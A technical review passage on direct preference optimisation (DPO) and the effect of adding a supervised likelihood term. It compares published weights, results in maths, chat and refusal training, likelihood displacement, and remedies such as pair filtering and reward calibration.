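Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, trace the problem to the labels. Most pairs have only one label, and DPO can lower its loss indefinitely by widening the margin as if that preference were certain. If no response occurs in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, the problem in the earlier three-response example extends to the whole dataset, so a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving every chosen response almost no probability. Such a policy is optimal for every β, though β affects how fast training approaches it.

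Their remedy is to train an explicit reward model r first and then make the policy's implicit rewards match it:

L_distill = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log( π_θ(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) + β log( π_θ(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )² ]

If the two responses' scores from the reward model differ by 2 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the log-probability gap has moved by 20. A move of 30 raises the loss, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling. But like the DPO loss, the new loss doesn't change if both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation yields the RLHF-optimal policy when the training pairs cover all possible responses, which no real dataset does.

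They also propose a pessimistic version, which uses a family of reward models and adds the penalty γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ), with weight γ. Like the KL constraint in CPO's derivation, this "forward" KL divergence amounts to a supervised loss, here on the reference model's responses. Adding it to DPO therefore gives RPO with the reference model as the baseline. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies this penalty under partial coverage in contextual bandits, the one-step decision problems that theorists use to model prompts and responses.

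The convexity problem also affects a theorem of Fisch and colleagues, which states that the policy that does best against the worst reward model in a family is always the optimal policy for one of the models in that family. The four-response example contradicts this for a family of two reward models. Each model's optimal policy earns only 0.20 if the other model is correct, while the averaged policy earns 0.50 in either case and has a smaller KL penalty.

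In their summarisation experiments, distillation performed about as well as existing direct methods on unbiased data, and outperformed them when they deliberately made length a misleading sign of quality in the training data. So the practical case for distillation is stronger when preference data is biased than it is in general.

### The same term with either sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) arrived at the supervised term independently in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method, VPO, fits a reward function to the comparisons but adds a penalty on the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could achieve under it. Reward functions that allow a high value therefore need strong support from the data. To make these values comparable, Cen and colleagues fix the average reward of a "calibration" distribution at zero. Rewriting the objective in terms of the policy gives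 the RPO loss, with the calibration distribution as the baseline.

Their theorem covers only linear rewards, where convexity is not an issue. Its bound also shrinks as 1/√N, but the constants depend on how well the data cover the learned policy as well as the optimal one. If the data miss some direction in feature space, their general limit on these constants grows with N, and the bound can become useless. Liu and colleagues' theorem is stronger in this respect.

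Cen and colleagues sum the DPO loss over pairs and weight the penalty by √N. For a loss averaged over pairs, this corresponds to a supervised weight of β/√N, which is 0.012β with 7,000 pairs and about 0.004β with 60,000. The second value is close to the 0.005β that Liu and colleagues chose by testing, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since neither theorem determines the best constant for a language model.

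In simulations with ten possible responses and a fixed dataset, VPO came closer to the best achievable value than the same procedure without the penalty. For online training, where the model can collect new comparisons, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the term, so it pushes the policy away from the calibration distribution. Overestimating a reward does less harm there, because trying the response produces data that correct the estimate. Huang and colleagues note that a closely related online method has guarantees without the convexity assumption. The pessimistic argument for imitating the chosen responses thus applies to fixed datasets, while the corresponding argument for online training favours exploration.

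## Does the supervised term help, and how strong should it be?

Published weights for the supervised term range from 1 to well under 0.01. They can't be compared without knowing whether each implementation sums or averages the chosen response's log-likelihood over its tokens.

### What a weight of 1 amounts to

DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up with a coefficient of β·σ(−m), where m is the margin. The table compares this push with the push from a supervised term of weight 1, for a 200-token response and β = 0.1.

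| Margin | DPO's push | Supervised term, summed | Supervised term, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.005 |

At the first step, the summed term is already 20 times as strong as DPO's push. The averaged term starts at a tenth of DPO's push and matches it when the margin reaches about 2.9. Either way, a supervised term with a fixed weight gains influence as training goes on. Multiplying the supervised term by σ(−m) would keep the ratio between the two constant. The gradient would then point in the same direction as that of a loss that scales down the rejected log-probability by a constant factor, much like the loss Hejna and colleagues used for robots.

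An averaged supervised term of weight 1 may not stop an early fall in the chosen response's probability. In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8. If w is DPO's push and μ is the supervised term's push, a small step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to μ − 0.6w. An averaged weight of 1 gives a μ of 0.005, so the chosen response's probability falls until w drops below 0.0083, at a margin of about 2.4, and then rises. To prevent the fall from the start, the averaged weight would have to be 6.

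### Large gains in mathematical reasoning

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for the term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 step-by-step solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from the solutions with the right final answer and the human-written solution, and the rejected ones came from the solutions with a wrong answer. They made ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.

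Their loss averages the supervised term over tokens. They set β to 0.1 and the term's weight λ to 1, after trying weights from 0.25 to 2. They repeated the experiment on MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
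| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Adding the supervised term raises DPO's score by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Both gains are far larger than the sampling error of the difference, which is about 1.8 points on GSM8K (1,319 test problems) and 0.7 on MATH (5,000). The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance.

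SFT before DPO doesn't replace the supervised term. On MATH, the DPO stage erased all of SFT's gains. With the term in the loss, prior SFT made no difference on GSM8K, where the score was 73.1 either way.

SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the chosen ones. Xu and colleagues had described this weakness of SFT in translation, and it explains why the combined loss can outperform either of its parts alone.

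Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of the chosen solutions. On GSM8K it fell under plain DPO and rose with the supervised term, which fits the accuracy scores. Plain DPO barely changed it on the other two tasks, yet accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and stayed flat on MATH. The log-probability of the chosen solutions is therefore only a rough guide to whether DPO is working.

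A supervised push one-tenth as strong as DPO's can matter this much partly because its relative strength grows as the margins widen. Both solutions in a pair also usually come from the same model and answer the same problem, so they share much of their wording. DPO's upward and downward pushes largely cancel on the shared wording, but nothing cancels the supervised push.

Pang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, each time using the latest model to write new solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6% in the next three rounds. Their comparison with plain DPO covers only the first round, so it doesn't show what the term contributes to repeated training.

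### Small gains in chat

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on the training recipes of two open Zephyr chat models, one based on Mistral-7B and the other on Gemma-7B. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback and the Gemma model on a much smaller mixture of public datasets. Other models had written the responses in both. The DPO and RPO runs differed only in the supervised term.

During training, the chosen responses kept a clearly higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, but the difference in quality was smaller. GPT-4 compared RPO's and DPO's answers to 150 held-out prompts and preferred RPO's 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With so few prompts, the sampling error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%.

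Public benchmarks gave similar results. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
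| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO leads in every row, but mostly by tiny margins. The largest margin, 3.7 points in the Mistral model's raw win rate, drops to 2.1 after the length adjustment, so longer answers may account for part of it.

The code probably summed the supervised term over tokens. With summing, the weight of 0.005β adds 1% to DPO's starting push. Averaging would have added only 0.005% for a 200-token response, which could hardly have produced a visible difference in log-probability.

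*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the weight more systematically, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best weight on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.03. The agreement rate in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

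| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with the supervised term (λ = 0.03) | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The term adds 1.8 points to the length-adjusted score and nothing to the unadjusted score. The 1.8 points somewhat overstate the benefit, because Yuan, Yu and colleagues picked the best of the five weights on the same benchmark they used to report the result.

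They stopped at a weight of 0.5 because the weighted supervised loss then roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token, but a sum over 200 tokens would have been in the hundreds. So the code evidently averaged the loss over tokens, although their formula doesn't divide by length.

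However, two terms with equal losses can push on the model with different strengths. The DPO baseline apparently used β = 0.01, which gives a starting push of 0.005. For a 200-token response, the largest supervised weight in the sweep adds a push half that size, and the best weight adds only 3% of it. The sweep therefore didn't test weights at which the supervised term dominates from the start, but it suggests that a very light term suits chat better than a moderate one.

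HyPO is the same as DPO when the reference model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. When the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, HyPO sets the reference's log-probability gap to zero. The margin on those pairs then starts below zero, so they keep a high weight for longer.

Like any constant offset, this can't keep the likelihood of a particular chosen response from falling. HyPO still beat the supervised term, which suggests that falling likelihood was not the main limit on DPO in this experiment. Longer answers may have helped, though. Like CPO, HyPO puts extra weight on many pairs with a longer chosen response. Its raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and its length-controlled rate by 4.5, which is consistent with longer answers.

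### A case where the term lowered accuracy

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, also worked on mathematics but found that the term could do harm. Their models solve problems over several turns by writing Python code and reading the output. Their version of DPO ignores the tokens that the Python interpreter returns, since the model didn't write them. As in Pang and colleagues' work, the final answer determines which solutions are right, and each new model writes the solutions for the next round.

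The main difference is the starting point. They first fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B for three passes over 510,000 worked solutions written by a stronger model. They also tried a version fine-tuned for only 100 steps, enough to learn to use Python.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | None | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| | DPO, three rounds | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| | DPO with the supervised term, up to three rounds | 81.7 | 49.5 |
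| Fine-tuned for 100 steps | None | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| | DPO, one round | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| | DPO with the supervised term, one round | 61.0 | 30.1 |

The supervised term lowered both scores for the fully fine-tuned model and raised both for the barely tuned one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model is badly underfitted. Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model, which fits that conclusion.

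However, the starting model may not explain the whole contrast, because the two halves of the experiment also differ in the number of rounds. The benefit appeared after one round and the harm over several. With the term, the fully fine-tuned model peaked in the second round, whereas plain DPO kept improving in the third. The losses of 2.2 and 1.7 points are also only about one and a half times the sampling error.

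Xiong and colleagues suggest that the term narrows the range of solutions a model writes, which leaves less varied data for the next round. In the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it. The model was therefore more certain of those solutions with the term, but log-probability doesn't directly measure variety. A separate test gives better support. Accuracy on MATH fell from 51.2% to 49.5% when all the training solutions came from the current model, instead of the usual mix in which a third came from the previous round's model.

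Another possible reason is that the pessimistic argument for the term doesn't cover online training like this. Cen and colleagues had reversed the term's sign for online training.

The learning rate may matter as well. Xiong and colleagues found that plain DPO ruined the model's reasoning within a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked well with freshly sampled solutions. Pang and colleagues used 7 × 10⁻⁷ and half the batch size, which means twice as many updates for the same data. A lower learning rate or a larger batch might therefore have provided some of the benefit they got from the term. Pang and colleagues' model was ten times larger, though, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

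### Does the term drown out the preferences?

Cho and colleagues argued in June 2025 that the supervised term can overwhelm the preference signal. They write that with β at 0.1 and λ at 1, its gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-probability is at least ten times DPO's. This is correct for the summed term in their formula, since DPO's gradient here never exceeds 0.1.

But their experiments probably averaged the supervised term over tokens. They used Hugging Face's training library and had to write only DPOP themselves, which implies that the supervised term came from the library. For a 200-token response, an averaged term starts at a tenth of DPO's push, so the claimed ratio would be reversed.

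The results also make it unlikely that the supervised term dominated early in training. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the small Qwen model scored 23.0% after SFT on the chosen responses, 25.3% after further training with DPO, and 26.0% after DPO with the supervised term. If the supervised term had overwhelmed the preference term, the last score should have stayed close to the SFT score.

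A more realistic concern is that the supervised term dominates late in training. Cho and colleagues found that the term made the model memorise the chosen responses over 100 training passes. They then asked the trained models to solve X² + 3 = 12. The model trained with the term produced a long string of meaningless fractions, and the plain DPO model did no better, repeating the equation over and over. The KL divergence from the reference model was 347 with the term and 372 without it, so the term didn't cause the drift here, but it did little to prevent it.

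Bounded DPO, the alternative proposed by Cho and colleagues, gave the correct answers of 3 and −3 and had a KL divergence of 177. They prove that when the loss weights the rejected response's current and reference probabilities equally, the chosen response's probability can never fall below half its starting value.

The proof covers a dataset with a single pair and assumes that the loss never rises during training. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the probability of an individual chosen response can still drop below the bound. Plain DPO, however, doesn't limit how far that probability can fall, even with a single pair.

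Cho and colleagues also plotted the combined loss for supervised weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, for a chosen response with a starting probability of 0.4. The plots for the two smallest weights look like plain DPO, a weight of 1 looks about right, and a weight of 10 is extreme. But a probability of 0.4 is typical of a single token, for which the sum and the average of the log-probabilities are the same, so the plots don't show what weight suits a response of several hundred tokens.

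### What separates the cases?

Neither the type of task nor the source of the data fully explains when the supervised term helps. The largest gain and the clearest loss both came in mathematics. Pang and colleagues doubt whether the term is necessary when other models wrote the responses, but it made DPO work in translation, where much of the data came from humans and other models.

A better predictor is how plain DPO compares with imitating good responses, which the table shows. For Gemma, the imitation column shows fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

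| Experiment | Imitation only | DPO | DPO with the term | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-70B-Chat | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 | +11.3 |
| MATH, Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 | +5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-70B-Chat | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | +2.0 |
| IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | 23.0 | 25.3 | 26.0 | +0.7 |
| GSM8K, fully fine-tuned Gemma | 79.2 | 83.9 | 81.7 | −2.2 |
| MATH, fully fine-tuned Gemma | 47.3 | 51.2 | 49.5 | −1.7 |

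The supervised term gave a large gain in the two cases where DPO did worse than imitation, but its effect was small or negative where DPO already did better. In Xu and colleagues' translation results, DPO also scored below SFT in both directions, and adding the term improved it in both.

This makes sense if the term mainly repairs a DPO run that is failing to learn from the chosen responses. When DPO is already learning from them, further imitation adds little and may hold the model back. The pattern was noticed after the fact in a handful of experiments with different models, so it needs a proper test. The comparison is easy to run because SFT on the chosen responses uses the same data as DPO and less compute.

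The starting checkpoint probably matters for the same reason. A model that has already learned from hundreds of thousands of good solutions has less to gain from imitation. A model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses still has much to gain. In Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, this fine-tuning brought Llama to only 65.2%, and adding the term to DPO afterwards still improved the result by 12.8 points.

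### How strong have useful weights been?

Converting the published weights to a common scale removes most of the disagreement about them. The next table compares the push from the supervised term with the push from the DPO term, assuming a 200-token response.

| Source | λ | β | Likely convention | Share of DPO's push at the start | Margin at which the pushes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
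| Liu and colleagues | 0.005β | any | Sum | 1% | 5.3 |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.01 | Average | 3% | 4.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | Average | 10% | 2.9 |
| Cho and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | Average | 10% | 2.9 |

A range of 1 to 10% is narrow compared with the range of nominal weights, and is what one would expect of a correction that should let the preference term dominate early in training. The largest gain came at the upper end, in mathematics, while the chat experiments used lower values. Nobody has run the same sweep on both kinds of task, so this difference may reflect the researchers' choices as much as the tasks.

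The share depends on answer length if the code averages the term over tokens, but not if it sums the term. With averaging, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the share is 40% for a 50-token answer and 2% for a 1,000-token one. An averaged term tuned on short answers may therefore be too weak for long chains of reasoning.

### Use in released models

Meta soon adopted the term for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a supervised weight of 0.2 with β at 0.1. Meta added the term to keep the format of responses stable and to stop the chosen responses from losing probability. The paper cites Pang and colleagues. If Meta averaged the term over tokens as they did, its push at the start of training was 2% of DPO's for a 200-token response.

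Nvidia used the term in Nemotron-4 340B, also released in 2024. According to the model's technical report, the preference data did not come from the reference policy, so Nvidia wanted to keep the trained model from moving too far from those data. This reasoning conflicts with the doubt about data from other models.

InternVL, a family of open models that take images as well as text, uses a loss called Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines DPO weighted 0.8, a loss that judges each response separately weighted 0.2, and a supervised term averaged over tokens and weighted 1. For a 200-token response and β = 0.1, the supervised term pushes about an eighth as hard as the DPO term at the start of training. InternVL3 kept this mixture in 2025.

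More recently, *Reg-DPO* (2025) added a supervised term to DPO for video generation. It uses real videos as the chosen examples and the model's own videos as the rejected ones, so it needs no human labels. The supervised loss on the real videos is meant to make training more stable. Like the translation pairs that combined a human reference with a model's output, these pairs differ in many ways besides quality, so a model can easily learn to separate them without producing better videos.

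## What harm remains when the preferred answer is protected?

A supervised term raises the probability of the chosen response, but DPO still pushes down the probability of the rejected one. Because the model uses the same parameters for every response, that push can also make good answers outside the training data less likely.

### Stable chosen responses, but worse routing

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured what a model loses when it trains on a loss of this kind. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and Yuan trained small adapters on 8 of its 32 layers. The three test tasks concern company filings with the US financial regulator:

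- **Extraction:** read a passage and return the company's ticker symbol, the section and the date in JSON, a structured text format.
- **Tool calls:** write a JSON request to one of eight tools.
- **Routing:** reply with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

Of the 549 training pairs, 378 compared a long analytical answer with a shortened copy without its numbers and dates. The other 171 compared a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool. No pair involved extraction or routing.

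Both parts of the loss used the average log-probability per token, with β and the supervised weight both set to 0.5. At the start of training, the supervised term therefore pushed up the probability of the chosen response twice as hard as the DPO term did, compared with only 1 to 10% as hard in the chat and mathematics experiments.

The table gives average accuracy over eight runs with different random seeds.

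| Task | Before | After | Change in points | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

A test may find no significant difference only because it has too little data. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which counts an ability as preserved only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. Extraction passed, tool calls narrowly failed, and routing failed in every run.

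Yuan fixed this plan before the main experiment but after pilot runs with two of the eight seeds. The other six seeds alone give similar changes of −0.2, −3.3 and −32.5 points. The plan's date comes from Yuan's own records, because the repository became public only in October 2026.

The average log-probability per token rose by only 0.05 for the chosen responses and fell by 14.2 for the rejected ones, so over 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses. That fall makes the rejected text less likely than it would be under a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of a million.

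The size of the fall depends on numerical precision. Yuan trained the adapters on a model whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. With the same adapters on the uncompressed model, the rejected responses fell by only 5.9 per token, and the chosen ones again stayed almost level.

Protecting the chosen responses did not protect correct answers in general. On the uncompressed model, the log-probability per token of correct answers to the test questions fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. These falls are a poor guide to lost accuracy, since tool calls lost over two-thirds as much log-probability as routing but only about a ninth as much accuracy.

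### A collapse that was mostly a change of format

In the pilot, exact string matching also made extraction appear to collapse midway through training. In one run, measured accuracy was 55.0% when the margin reached 3. In 69 of the 72 answers marked wrong, the model had only written the section differently, for example "1" instead of "Item 1". Counting those answers as correct raised accuracy to 98.1%.

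Yuan settled on the more lenient scoring rule before the main experiment. The change of format affected 37% of extraction answers at a margin of 3, but only 9% at the end. A person would understand either format, but software that expects "Item 1" might fail on the other. The lenient score therefore measures whether an answer's content is correct, not whether the output would work unchanged.

The routing loss has no such explanation, because the model chose wrong labels or invented new ones, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2.

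| Average margin | Routing accuracy | Invented labels | Wrong but valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.1 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.1 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.7 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

### Did the push against rejected responses cause the loss?

Routing accuracy was lowest at a margin of about 3. It then recovered slightly, even as the rejected responses' log-probability per token fell from 6 below its starting value to 14 below. The size of the margin therefore does not measure the harm.

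The timing still fits DPO as a cause of the damage. At a margin of 3, DPO's weight on a pair is less than a tenth of its starting value, so the damage came when this weight was largest. But the supervised term was also training the model to write answers of about 200 words, which could make a model lose the ability to reply with a bare label even if the training used no rejected responses.

Distinguishing these causes would require one run without the supervised term and another with only that term. Yuan leaves the first for future work. The experiment shows that a model can lose an ability while its chosen responses stay stable, but not which part of the loss is responsible.

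Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a short label is least like the long prose in the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to test this. Extraction also had the advantage that at least 81 of its 160 test items used a company and filing section that appeared in the preference data. The results come from one small model and artificial pairs that were easy to tell apart, so they may not carry over to larger models or human preferences.

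### Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

Razin and colleagues saw more serious harm when they used plain DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

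DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of wording that most refusals share.

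The training settings probably made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate they tried at which the loss still fell, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is about seven times the rate Pang and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments. The result is a clear warning about training on pairs of refusals, but a lower learning rate might do less damage.

### How similar answers can favour the opposite answer

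A simpler experiment with one-word answers shows how probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector.

When DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' vectors. Whatever the vectors have in common, such as negation, largely cancels out. Another token gains probability if its vector points in the direction of the remaining difference.

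Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, and the first separates negative from positive answers. The difference between "No" and "Never" in the table below is (0.2, 2). One step of size 1 along it has these effects, leaving aside changes to the token vectors themselves:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | +1.8 | 60% | 51% |
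| Yes | (1, 1) | +2.2 | 38% | 49% |
| Never | (−1.2, −1) | −2.24 | 2% | 0.03% |

"No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains more than either.

Razin and colleagues saw this happen in OLMo-1B, a small open model. After five training steps on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average. The reversal was brief, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space before it. A longer run can undo some displacement, but a model saved too early would give the wrong answer.

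### Finding the harmful pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A high score predicts that DPO will lower the probability of the chosen response. The score's formula resembles the condition that Jian and colleagues derived from the gradients, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It is an approximation because it sets many varying coefficients to one, but it needs only one forward pass over the data.

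To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each taken from a different part of the CHES ranking. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained it in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement, even though Pal and colleagues had identified nearly identical pairs as the worst case.

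The CHES score partly reflects response length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, CHES would equal |y_w| × (|y_l| − |y_w|), where |y| is the number of tokens. A pair with 100 chosen and 200 rejected tokens would score +10,000, and swapping the lengths would give −20,000. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, but their test did not compare CHES with length difference as a predictor. For the refusal data, they used a length-corrected version of the score.

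### Filtering compared with a supervised term

On the refusal data, the pairs with the highest length-corrected scores were mostly two refusals or two non-refusals. Razin and colleagues compared DPO on all the pairs with three alternatives:

| Training | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | Large fall |
| DPO with a supervised term | No fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | Larger rise than with the supervised term |
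| DPO on separate human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal | No fall |

Of the three supervised weights tested (0.01, 0.1 and 1), 0.1 gave the highest refusal rate for Llama and 1 did for Gemma. Even with the best weight for each model, the supervised term was less effective than filtering.

One likely reason is that a supervised term trains the model to imitate whichever response is labelled as chosen. If both responses comply with a harmful request, the model learns to comply. If both are refusals, the term helps keep the chosen refusal probable, but DPO still lowers the probability of the other. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate. Filtering removes most of these pairs, whereas a supervised term leaves them in the data and has to counteract their effects.

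However, the comparison favours filtering in another way. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. With one pass over the data, the filtered run may have made a single update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Fewer updates would limit the damage from any data, though they can't easily explain why refusals rose. Training on a random sample of 18 pairs would have been a useful control.

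Filtering also requires discarding most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The experiment with human-labelled pairs suggests a less wasteful remedy, which is to collect pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. In that run the chosen responses became more likely without any supervised term, though the learning rate was also five times lower.

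### Balancing the two pushes

There are also ways to limit the damage without changing the data. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how strongly training must push the chosen response up, relative to how strongly it pushes the rejected one down, for a small step to lower the rejected response's probability without lowering the chosen one's.

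Let k be the strength of the upward push divided by that of the downward push. As before, g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. If the cosine ρ between them is positive, the condition is

ρ · ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖ ≤ k ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖

Below this range both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely. The range narrows as the gradients become more alike and shrinks to a single point when they have the same direction.

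In the earlier example, the gradients had lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, so k must lie between 1.6 and 2.5. The table shows what happens at the start of training with β = 0.1 and a 200-token chosen response.

| Loss | k | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Falls | Falls |
| DPO with an averaged supervised term, weight 1 | 1.1 | Falls | Falls |
| DPO with a summed supervised term, weight 1 | 21 | Rises | Rises |
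| DPO with reward calibration | 2 | Rises | Falls |

A supervised term with a fixed weight can't keep k in the right range, because k grows with the margin. If the gradients stayed the same, the averaged term would keep k there only for margins between 2.4 and 3.4. Beyond that, the rejected response would become more likely too. Chen and colleagues observed this problem with CPO on small Pythia models, where the probabilities of both responses often rose.

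Their remedy, reward calibration, sets k to ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖, which makes the two pushes equally long. It multiplies the upward push and divides the downward push by the same factor. In the example this factor is √2, so DPO's two coefficients of 0.05 become 0.071 and 0.035. The chosen response then gains a little, but the gap between the responses grows less than half as fast as before.

Measuring the full gradients at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the layers nearest the output and smooths the estimates over time. This added about 3% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

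### Does calibration make better models?

The table gives average benchmark scores. The Pythia average covers four benchmarks and the others cover six.

| Model | DPO | DPO, calibrated | CPO | CPO, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.9 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral is almost certainly not a normal effect of calibration. The model scored 36.1 before preference training, and DPO without calibration scored 36.8 after two passes over the data instead of one.

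On three benchmarks, the uncalibrated DPO model has the same scores, to two decimal places, as a failed run with a different loss. On the other three, it scores about as well as the models that trained successfully, and calibration changed its scores by −0.2, +0.1 and +0.6 points, all within sampling error. An error in the evaluation would explain this pattern better than a real collapse would.

The Pythia results are more credible. Calibration raised DPO's average by 1.9 points, and a judge model preferred the calibrated model's answers to the uncalibrated one's 70.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. But CPO without calibration had a higher benchmark average than calibrated DPO. Calibration added at most 0.4 points to CPO on any of the three models, so it adds little to a loss that already has a supervised term. Chen and colleagues did not test DPO with such a term.

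They also tested losses that handle the two responses separately. One of them, DIL-BCE, gives the chosen response more weight the further its probability falls below the reference, and stops lowering the rejected response's probability once it has fallen far enough. If training has lowered the chosen log-probability by 30 and the rejected one by 50, DIL-BCE puts nearly all the weight on raising the chosen response's probability, while DPO still weights the two responses equally.

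This did not consistently improve the models either. Without calibration, DIL-BCE beat DPO by 1.4 points on Pythia but lost to it by 1.1 points on Qwen.

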